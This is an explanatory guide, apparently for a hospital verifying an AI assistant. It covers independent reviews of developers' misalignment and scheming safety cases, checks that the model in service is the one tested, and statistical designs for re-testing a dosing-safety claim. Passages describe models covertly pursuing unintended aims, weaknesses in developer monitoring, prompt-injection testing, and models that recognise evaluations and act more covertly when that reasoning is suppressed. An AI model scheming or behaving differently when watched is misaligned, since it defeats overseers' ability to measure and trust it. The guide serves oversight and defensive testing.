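In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low for the models it had in mid-July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that rating for METR in October. The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

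Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or training meant to align the models with its intentions. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

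So METR accepted the rating but not much of the argument for it. This matters to anyone relying on the rating, because confidence based on a model's limited ability weakens with each more capable model. A register entry that read "METR agrees: low" would leave out this distinction. After a review like this one, the hospital could reasonably lower its doubt score for the catastrophic-risk claim from 3 to 2, reducing the priority from 9 to 6, but a score of 1 would be too low.

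METR had much deeper access for its next reviews, published on November 5, which concerned the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

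The public could read the complete October review, for which the reviewers had seen only one document. The reviewers had seen far more in November, but the public had to trust more of their reasoning without seeing it.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and the company's tests indicated that Gemini did not have both.

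*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of this argument by six outsiders. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns. Then they checked its scope and logic together, identified ways the model could cause severe harm, weighed the evidence and developed three arguments against DeepMind's conclusion. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the team otherwise worked from public documents.

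Many of the problems the reviewers found concerned what the claim covered. The safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They could not tell whether "the model" included its tools, memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" extended to all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. The reviewers also wanted to know how long the case was supposed to remain valid.

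A more serious problem was the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had inferred from it that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The reviewers found no formal threat model, case studies or data supporting the premise, and they gave two counterexamples that required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

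The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both it and the CrowdStrike failure were accidents, so they do not show how well oversight would work against a saboteur. The CrowdStrike failure is still a good counterexample to the claim that people under ordinary oversight "cannot" cause severe harm. DeepMind's published argument therefore did not support such a broad conclusion, although some of the missing material may exist inside Google. This does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers also praised the safety case as unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying a model, and they could review it this way only because DeepMind published it.

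Few deployers can spare four person-months for a review, and at the rate Anthropic released models in 2026, about three new ones would come out before it ended. But the most basic checks take little time. A hospital employee could spend an hour with a safety case and find out whether it defines the harm, the system and the users it covers. If it doesn't, the claim may not apply to the hospital's assistant.

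### Who can test what

| Subject | Who can check it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing advice and other replies from the deployer's own assistant | The deployer | The ordinary interface and qualified graders |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | The deployer for known attacks, a hired specialist for new ones | A copy of the assistant with fictional patient records |
| Dangerous abilities in biology or cyberattack | A government institute or specialist assessor | A model with its safeguards off, and a secure place to test it |
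| Monitoring and safeguards inside the developer | An assessor with confidential access | Internal records and interviews with staff |
| Overall catastrophic risk | An assessor with confidential access, or a government | The full argument and the unredacted evidence |

An ordinary customer tests the model and its safeguards together. This suits the hospital's check of dosing advice, but it makes a dangerous ability hard to measure, because a refusal does not show what the model could have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI tested Mythos 5's hacking skills on a version without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. A hospital group has no reason to ask for such a version and no safe place to run it.

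Customers cannot detect some failures. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in the filters' coverage of Anthropic's contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A customer who tested the filters during that period could still have found them working perfectly. Anthropic disclosed the problem itself in its August report.

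The hospital's staff can do part of the testing for hidden instructions by trying published attacks on a copy of the assistant. But an experienced attacker will think of others, so the hospital should hire a specialist at least once before launch. It should first get the developer's written permission, since a tester's attack can look like a real one. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors and researchers who test AI systems in good faith and follow established practice.

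They also recommend an accreditation programme for auditors, with different certificates for different specialities, and a body to oversee the auditors. Until a recognised programme exists, a deployer has to judge an assessor's competence from its previous work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

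### Sharing the results

Hospitals that use the same model could divide up the testing. One could test dosing advice while another hired a specialist in hidden instructions, and each could use the other's results. Each shared result should include the model snapshot, the date, the system prompt or a description of it, the tools and filters in use, the grading rules, and the number of failures and attempts.

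A hospital still needs its own test of a high-priority claim, even when another hospital has shared a result. Anthropic's failure rate for harmful requests differed about elevenfold between claude.ai and the API, and two hospitals' assistants may also differ considerably. If a neighbouring hospital found a 0.5% rate of dangerous dosing advice, the hospital group could test less than it would have without that result, but it should not skip the test. Failures are more useful to share, because when one hospital finds a hidden instruction that works, every other user of the model can try it the same day.

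The hospitals should keep most of their test questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise train or tune the model to pass them. But they have to show the developer enough failures for it to fix the problem, and should replace those questions afterwards.

Evidence from audits with confidential access is harder to publish because it may be commercially valuable or useful to attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary or redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Cotra would like evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders cannot tell whether its investigation was careful or lenient. METR's November assessment shows how difficult it is to publish evidence, even for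 an organisation that wants to.

### Independence and who pays

An assessor should be free to reach and publish an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It also announced, on October 15, that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, an improvement on the terms of the misalignment review. The company can still require some redactions, and the six evaluators use its equipment and offices.

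A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do this job. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks many of these relationships would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. Gyges also considers METR too small and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

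METR's record since then partly answers this criticism. METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate while Anthropic still had a veto, and in November it said that the company might already have crossed its own warning threshold. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would hardly have published either conclusion. But however well METR behaves, Anthropic still decides who gets access and for how long, and METR has no legal power to demand records, as bank supervisors do.

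Companies usually pay for their own audits, which gives auditors a reason to keep them happy. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard contracts that make it harder for developers to shop around for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits. If deployers such as hospitals pay, the auditor's interests are closer to theirs, but no single hospital could afford a full review, and each would prefer that the others pay. A hospital association or insurer could collect a small fee from every member and commission the review. Governments can fund audits from taxes or refuse to buy from unaudited developers.

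The hospital can have a conflict of interest too when it re-tests the assistant, because the team that chose it and promised savings has reasons to want it to pass. The hospital should pay for the dosing test from its patient-safety budget and have pharmacists from outside the project grade the replies without knowing which model or version wrote each one. It could share the cost of a hidden-instructions specialist with other hospitals and use published reviews to check the catastrophic-risk claim.

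## Confirming that the model in service is the model that was tested

A re-test can support or contradict a system card only if both concern the same version of the model. If the hospital group tested a claim about Fable 5 through an alias that now points to Fable 5.1, it might measure the newer model's higher failure rate and wrongly accuse Anthropic of understating the older one's. It would be more dangerous if the hospital trusted a claim about one model because of a good result on another. Staff should therefore start with an identity check, a quick test of whether the model answering them is the one the developer evaluated. Drug factories must likewise check the identity of every lot of an ingredient, even from a supplier they trust.

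### From the card to the reply

An outsider can connect a card to a model's reply only if the card names the exact snapshot the developer tested and the interface returns the same name. The outsider also needs some assurance that the system behind that name still has the weights, system prompt and filters from the test. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, call this connection a chain of custody. They looked for it at nine developers that sell access to their own models and also examined seven hosts, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI, which run various companies' models for customers.

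One rater used public documents and ordinary API access to score the developers on 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in total, and the hosts on four separate questions. The developers averaged 16.4 points, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23.

| What the developer does | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Puts version names or dates in its API | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
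| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the evaluated snapshot in its safety document | 1 |
| Lets an outsider match a response to its evaluation | 0 |
| Permits benchmarking in its terms of service | 3 |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main but does not specify which of the API's dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, OpenAI tested. Anthropic was the only developer that named a snapshot it had evaluated. Abraham and Bucknall count this as only partly meeting their criterion, because some of the results in Anthropic's cards come from other snapshots. Even when the snapshot is named, a customer has to trust Anthropic that the API is serving it.

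The scores depend on one person's judgement. The co-author checked whether the evidence justified each score but did not score the developers independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. The zero in the table is probably more reliable than the totals, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. It means they found no public way to verify that the model in service is the one that was tested, but a developer may still keep a perfect record internally.

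Aliases are the most obvious weak point. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases of the underlying model in nineteen months. It listed the releases publicly, so customers who read its notes could have known the model had changed. Release notes are less helpful for smaller changes. Eight of the nine developers keep a public changelog, but only two flag changes relevant to safety.

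The same model can also behave differently on different hosts. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not have, so a result from OpenAI's API may not hold for the same snapshot on Azure. Some hosts also quantize models, storing the weights with less numerical precision to save money, but only Together AI disclosed the precision for each model.

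### Faults that changed behaviour without a new version

In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude made its answers worse while the model names stayed the same. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises Anthropic's post-mortem. One fault was a routing error involving the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. The error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on August 31. A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 for nine. A bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program for a particular chip, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

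The longest-running fault lasted from August 5 to September 4, according to Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The company admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic*, 2025). Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine.

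Willison recorded that Jason Clinton of Anthropic responded to earlier complaints about Claude 3 by saying that the model file "never changes and is immutable once loaded". That may also have been true in 2025, but identical files can produce different answers when the routing, server settings or compiler change. A hospital that had pinned Sonnet 4 would have had the right snapshot all month but could still have received bad answers.

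Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning.
- On March 26 it introduced a bug that made the model lose its earlier reasoning in some sessions.
- On April 16 it added a system-prompt instruction that limited the length of replies. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

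Anthropic told users about the lower reasoning setting inside the product. None of the three changes affected customers who called the models directly through the API. A hospital that builds its own software on the API avoids faults of this kind, but is responsible for testing its own prompts and settings.

### Pinning, hashes and fixed prompts

The hospital's software should call a dated snapshot instead of an alias, store the model name returned with each reply, and compare it with the name in the register of claims. This takes almost no effort and catches version changes that the developer labels, but it cannot catch a change made under the same name, because the developer supplies the name.

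A content hash, a short string computed from a file, is stronger evidence because any change to the file almost certainly changes the string. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each deployment by its hash and keeps old versions available, so a tester who recorded the hash can later call the same version. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other companies and take Replicate as proof that the technology is practical. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names. A hospital could compute the hash itself if it ran an open-weight model (one whose weights are free to download) on its own servers.

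Cryptography could in principle remove the need for trust by proving that a particular model produced a particular answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that one such scheme takes several minutes to generate proofs for a model with 13 billion weights. That is too slow for an assistant that answers patients.

With a closed model, the hospital has to judge from behaviour whether the model has changed. It could write 100 requests, run them on the day of its first complete re-test, save the replies, and repeat the requests every week with the same settings and grading. One new failure would mean little, but a rise from two failures to ten would suggest a change, because chance would produce a rise that large less than 2% of the time if nothing had changed. Some of the requests should be ones that filters are meant to stop, since harmless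 prompts will not reveal that the developer has retuned a filter.

A well-known comparison of this kind shows how grading can mislead. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same tasks. The share of its programming answers that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the June version had put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running directly, and that the study had not tested whether the code inside the marks was correct. The change could still break software that needed bare code, but it was poor evidence of weaker programming. As Chauvin and colleagues note, the study also compared two openly different versions, so it did not catch a silent update. A hospital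 that saves the full replies can grade them again if it later finds a flaw in its grading.

### Detecting a change from outside

Running 100 requests and grading them takes staff time. Researchers have developed cheaper methods that a customer can automate.

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token, and average the log probabilities over several requests, because the values vary slightly even when nothing has changed. They then repeatedly and randomly shuffle the old and new results together to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

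In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes using only the model's visible output. They look for prompts where two tokens are tied as the most likely, by sending each candidate prompt three times at temperature zero, the least random setting, and keeping those that give different answers. Even a slight change in the weights can break the tie, after which the model gives only one of the two answers. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then collect three new answers to each prompt for every later check.

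If the ties are exact, an unchanged model has a 1/4 chance of giving the same answer three times in a row on one prompt, and a (1/4)⁵ chance, or about one in 1,000, of doing so on all five. With hourly checks, an alarm that required this result on all five prompts would go off by chance eight or nine times a year. The hospital should therefore repeat the check before acting on an alarm. In their monitoring, the researchers counted a change only if it persisted for at least four days.

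*KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) addresses a different problem, resellers that charge for one model and supply a cheaper one. Its test asks for obscure numerical facts that the genuine model answers consistently, rightly or wrongly, and that other models tend to answer differently. It flags a service only if the service's answers differ from the genuine model's earlier answers significantly more often than the genuine model's own repeat answers do. Claude Opus 4.6 differed from its earlier answers on 4.3% of questions, while one reseller's supposed Opus 4.6 differed from them on 47.9%.

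| | Log probabilities | Tied answers | Obscure facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed to detect | Any change | Any change | A different model |
| Accuracy in controlled tests | AUC 0.915, on five small open models | AUC 0.90, on nine small open models | 155 of 155 substitutions caught, with no false alarms in 16 trials |
| Cost | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | $2.20 a year for 15 requests an hour | At most $0.67 per audit, after set-up |
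| What it needs | Log probabilities, which 23% of services returned | A visible first word and a tied prompt, available on 78% of 131 services | Trusted access to the genuine model |

AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It is not an error rate, because the error rates depend on which score the tester chooses as the threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold catches more changes but also causes more false alarms. The yearly costs assume the prices of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

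Both methods for detecting any change also found signs of changes in commercial services. Using log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes while monitoring 189 services for more than four months, or 0.86 per service per year. OpenAI's 19 services showed none. Using tied answers, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services within 23 days. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of the eight, in which the company had redirected a Mistral model's name to an entirely different model. Most of the other suspected changes have no such confirmation. Neither rate is a good estimate for a leading developer's main model, because almost all the changes found with log probabilities involved open-weight models, and the tests with tied answers excluded expensive models.

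The results for obscure facts are more directly relevant, because Fang and colleagues included recent flagship models. In September 2026 they added 28 trials on genuine models, again without a false alarm. With no false alarms in 44 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. Across six set-ups, including a medical triage prompt with retrieved documents, the method also detected all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 trials. Four rival methods each raised between 6 and 29 false alarms in the same 30 trials. Fang and colleagues invented the method and adapted the rivals themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.

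A fault that affects only some requests is harder to find. In simulations, two rounds of the obscure-facts test detected substitution 95% of the time only once 15–34% of requests went to a cheap substitute, or 22–55% to a model of similar class. Anthropic's routing error affected 16% of requests in its worst hour and involved no substitute model, so an occasional check would probably have missed it.

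All three methods also need a trustworthy starting point. If the developer's API was already serving a different version from the one described in the card when the hospital took its first sample, the hospital would record the wrong version as genuine and every later check would pass. The hospital can gather good evidence that the model has not changed since its own re-test, but it still depends on the developer for assurance that this model is the one the card describes.

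A sensible routine would be to run the tied-answers check daily, send the 100 fixed requests weekly, and run the obscure-facts check before each re-test. API charges would be trivial, and most of the cost would be staff time for grading replies and investigating alarms.

### Terms to ask for in a contract

The hospital should get written permission to test. Of the six developers that Abraham and Bucknall counted as restricting benchmarking, only Cohere mentions it explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against competing uses, which could plausibly cover benchmarking. A hospital that tests its own patient assistant is not a competitor and seems unlikely to meet objections. Its position is less clear if it publishes the results or shares them with other hospitals, so the permission should cover both. Anthropic enforced a competing-product clause in July 2025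 when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

The contract should also name the snapshot, guarantee its availability for a minimum period, and provide an overlap period for the hospital to test the replacement before switching. Retirement dates can differ between hosts. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while the date listed for AWS Bedrock was September 10. Moving to another host could allow more time, but the hospital would have to re-test the assistant there because the filters might differ.

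Notice of changes is harder to specify. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that telling users about every change would overload them, and that a clinician has no realistic chance to read update documents during acute care. They propose thresholds for deciding which changes to disclose to whom, and Abraham and Bucknall propose events that should trigger disclosure. The hospital could ask the developer to tell the hospital's technical staff about every change to weights, system prompts, filters and routing. The staff would then tell clinicians only about changes that affect how they should use the assistant. For faults, the hospital should ask for the dates, the models and the share of requests affected. Anthropic published these details after the 2025 incident.

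If the hospital can get only one of these terms, it should probably choose notice of changes to the system around the model. Five of the nine developers already document snapshots that customers can pin, and few are likely to object when a customer tests its own product. But a hospital has no reliable way to tell on its own when a developer has retuned a filter.

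## Re-testing a measured claim

Once staff have checked which model is answering, the hospital group can begin full verification, the first complete re-test of the claims it chose. It starts by testing whether the top claim in its register holds for its own assistant. The developer claims that under 1% of risky requests get dangerous dosing advice.

### Turning the claim into a pass mark

Staff first have to define a risky request and a dangerous reply. They might call a request risky if a wrong answer about a dose could cause serious harm, and a reply dangerous if following it could seriously harm a patient. Telling someone with arthritis to take methotrexate every day would be dangerous, because the usual dose is weekly. So would reassuring a parent whose child has swallowed too many tablets.

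The hospital should also consider whether a 1% failure rate is good enough. If patients send 2,000 risky requests a month, that rate means about 20 dangerous replies. The hospital may well want a stricter limit before it lets the assistant answer patients without a nurse. But it still has to use the developer's figure to test the developer's claim.

A sample can give an upper bound on the failure rate, but not the exact rate. The upper bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at a stated confidence. A reasonable pass mark is an upper bound of no more than 1% at 95% confidence. With this pass mark, an assistant whose true failure rate is 1% or higher has at most a 5% chance of passing. This does not mean that an assistant that passes has a 95% chance of a failure rate below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the hospital knew before the test.

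### Choosing the requests

A failure rate describes only the kind of request used in the test. OpenAI acknowledges that developers usually build traditional evaluations around specific kinds of misbehaviour, in situations where it has occurred before, so the results may be a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use. The hospital can avoid this by sampling real messages. Pharmacists would go through the past year's messages, mark the risky ones and remove anything that identifies a patient, and a computer would draw the test requests from them at random.

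Staff will also want to write some especially hard requests, such as a question about a child with kidney disease who takes four medicines. These belong in a separate set with its own result. The hospital can use failures in this set to find what to fix, but the failure rate does not estimate how often patients will get dangerous advice.

An assistant can have a low overall failure rate and still fail often on one kind of request. If only 30 of the sampled requests concern children and the assistant handles all 30 safely, its failure rate on children's doses could still be as high as 9.5%. A hospital that relies on the assistant for children's doses needs a full-sized sample of those requests.

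### Settings and scoring

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published test results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model and measure, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt template or the temperature. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

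The hospital should test with the settings its patients get and record all of them, including the temperature, amount of reasoning and length limit. Each request should start a new conversation, since an earlier exchange could influence the reply. The record lookups need fictional patients with plausible histories.

An assistant that refused every question would never recommend a wrong dose, so the hospital should count unnecessary refusals separately and set a limit for them too. A refusal can also be dangerous. If a patient describes an overdose and the assistant says only that it cannot discuss medicines, the pharmacists should grade the reply as a failure.

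Two pharmacists should grade every reply independently, and a third should settle disagreements. A model could do the first round of grading more cheaply, but a pharmacist would have to confirm each flag, because a model that wrongly flagged 2% of safe replies would make a perfect assistant appear to fail the test. To estimate how many dangerous replies the model misses, staff can mix in some that they wrote themselves.

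### How many requests a clean result needs

The simplest plan passes the assistant only if it gives no dangerous replies at all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability that one reply is safe is 1 − *p*, and the probability that *n* independent replies are all safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The hospital wants this to be no more than 5% when *p* equals its limit. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

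n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which the hospital rounds up to a whole number. For a limit of 1%, the formula gives 298.07, so the test needs 299 requests. A handy approximation is that after *n* clean replies the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

| Upper bound if there are no failures | Requests | Grading time at 3 minutes a reply | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
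|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 3 hours | 94% | 74% |
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours | 74% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 hours | 5% | Almost 0% |

The 299-request test often fails assistants that satisfy the claim. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would fail the test about one time in four, and one with a rate of 0.5% would pass only about 22% of the time. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the claim is false. Passing doesn't prove that the rate is near zero either, since an assistant with a 0.5% rate can pass by luck.

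The formula assumes that the graders catch every dangerous reply. If they missed one in five, a true rate of 1% would appear as 0.8%, and the hospital would need 373 clean replies instead of 299.

### Allowing some failures

A hospital can reject fewer good assistants by testing more requests and allowing a few failures, as factories do in acceptance sampling. All four plans below give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

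| Failures allowed | Requests | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

The second plan looks like the best tradeoff for the hospital. It adds about nine hours of grading for each pharmacist but cuts the chance of rejecting an assistant with a 0.1% rate from 26% to 8%. The pharmacists should still investigate the one dangerous reply that the plan allows, and the hospital may decide to fix its prompt and start again with new requests.

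Staff have to choose the plan before they see any results. Suppose they start with 299 requests, get one failure, and then send another 174 to switch to the 473-request plan. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% can now pass either with no failures in the first round or with one failure in the first round and none in the second. Its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Repeating the whole test until the assistant passes would raise that chance much more.

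The reporting standard that Reed and colleagues applied to developers' cards, called STREAM, makes a useful checklist for the written plan. It covers the number of questions, the scoring method, the agreement between graders, the exact model version, the safeguards in place and the number of runs. It also covers the result that would overturn the conclusion, and whether the testers registered it in advance. The hospital's plan might look like this:

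| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant gives dangerous dosing advice in response to under 1% of risky requests |
| System | Named snapshot with the current prompt, record lookups, filter and settings |
| Requests | 473 different messages, drawn at random from the past year's risky ones, each sent once |
| Grading | Two pharmacists, with a third for disagreements |
| Pass mark | No more than one dangerous reply |
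| Technical errors | Staff resend the request once; a second error counts as a failure |
| Stopping rule | No extra requests after grading starts |

### Repeated runs of one request

Sending 60 requests five times each produces 300 replies, but it is a much weaker test than sending 300 different requests. If the assistant answers a question about insulin safely the first time, it will probably do so the next four times, so those replies add little evidence.

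Statisticians measure this overlap with the correlation ρ between replies to the same request. With *m* runs of each request, the effective number of independent trials is roughly the number of replies divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 replies count as 100 trials, and a clean result gives an upper bound of about 3%. If ρ is 1, they count as 60 trials and the bound is 4.9%.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recommends handling this by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling whole tasks from the results and seeing how much the answer varies. Bootstrapping does not work when a test found no failures, because every resample will also have none. Such a test also gives no information about ρ, so the cautious choice is to count requests rather than replies.

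Repeated runs help find requests that the assistant handles safely only some of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, they averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Each of the five succeeded on every family at least once, so they were capable of solving all of them.

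These results probably exaggerate how inconsistent the models are in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five slightly older models got it wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which a text assistant doesn't need. The pattern is still relevant to rare, dangerous questions. If the assistant gives a dangerous answer to a particular overdose question 20% of the time, a single try will miss the problem 80% of the time and five tries will miss it 33% of the time.

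The single-try rate is the right measure of how often patients get dangerous advice, because a patient normally asks once. The hospital should therefore send each of its 473 requests once. To check consistency separately, it could then take the 20 requests where a mistake would be most harmful, reword each one three ways, and send each of the resulting 80 versions five times.

### Comparing the result with the developer's figure

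The hospital's test has three possible outcomes. The assistant passes if it has no more than one failure in 473. Ten or more failures are good evidence that the true rate is above 1%, because an assistant at exactly 1% would do that badly only about 2% of the time. Two to nine failures neither confirm nor contradict the claim. Six failures, for example, is a measured rate of 1.3%, but an assistant with a true rate of 1% would have at least six about a third of the time. The hospital might reasonably refuse to launch the assistant after six failures, but it shouldn't accuse the developer of making a false claim.

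A developer's own figure is uncertain too. Suppose the developer reports no failures in 300 requests and an outsider finds two in another 300. If the true failure rates were equal, both failures would occur in the outsider's test about a quarter of the time. If there were five failures, all five would occur there about 3% of the time.

Results often disagree, even in routine testing. Reuel and colleagues found that when more than one organisation had reported a result for the same model and measure, the results differed by more than their 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Small changes in wording can cause such differences. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite AISI work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in which scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was a question.

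A difference in safeguards can make a comparison more informative if it is clear which setup should produce more failures. For its Claude Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic tested the model's behavior as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. A customer who repeated those tests on the production system should find fewer failures, so a higher failure rate would be a strong reason to doubt the published figure. A lower rate would be unsurprising and would not confirm the figure. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue more generally that a test result can support an upper bound on failures in real use if the test conditions make failure more likely.

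Ten failures would show that the hospital's assistant does not meet the limit, but the hospital would have to repeat the test on the bare model to check the developer's claim. It should also ask the developer for sample questions and grading rules, and invite it to grade some of the failed replies. If the developer would pass half of them, part of the disagreement is about what counts as dangerous.

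A hospital's test contradicts the developer's claim only if it uses the same model snapshot, equivalent settings and safeguards, comparable requests and the same grading rules, and finds more failures than chance would readily explain. The hospital should then repeat the test on a new sample before reporting the result, because one that tests many claims will occasionally get an extreme result by luck.

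### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves better in tests than in use could pass honestly and still be unsafe. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI, 2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure alone doesn't show that the model was sure it was being evaluated or that it changed its behaviour.

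Models may also recognise that they are being tested without writing it down. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs of test recognition on about 26% of problems in a programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. The forum writer cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's pipeline linked this kind of recognition to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The card contains little or no information about whether recognition made those choices better or worse, which a customer would need to know.

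Some of the strongest evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour comes from an experiment by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, which Vishwarupe and colleagues describe. The model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and fewer when they added reasoning about being in a test. OpenAI also says that this kind of awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

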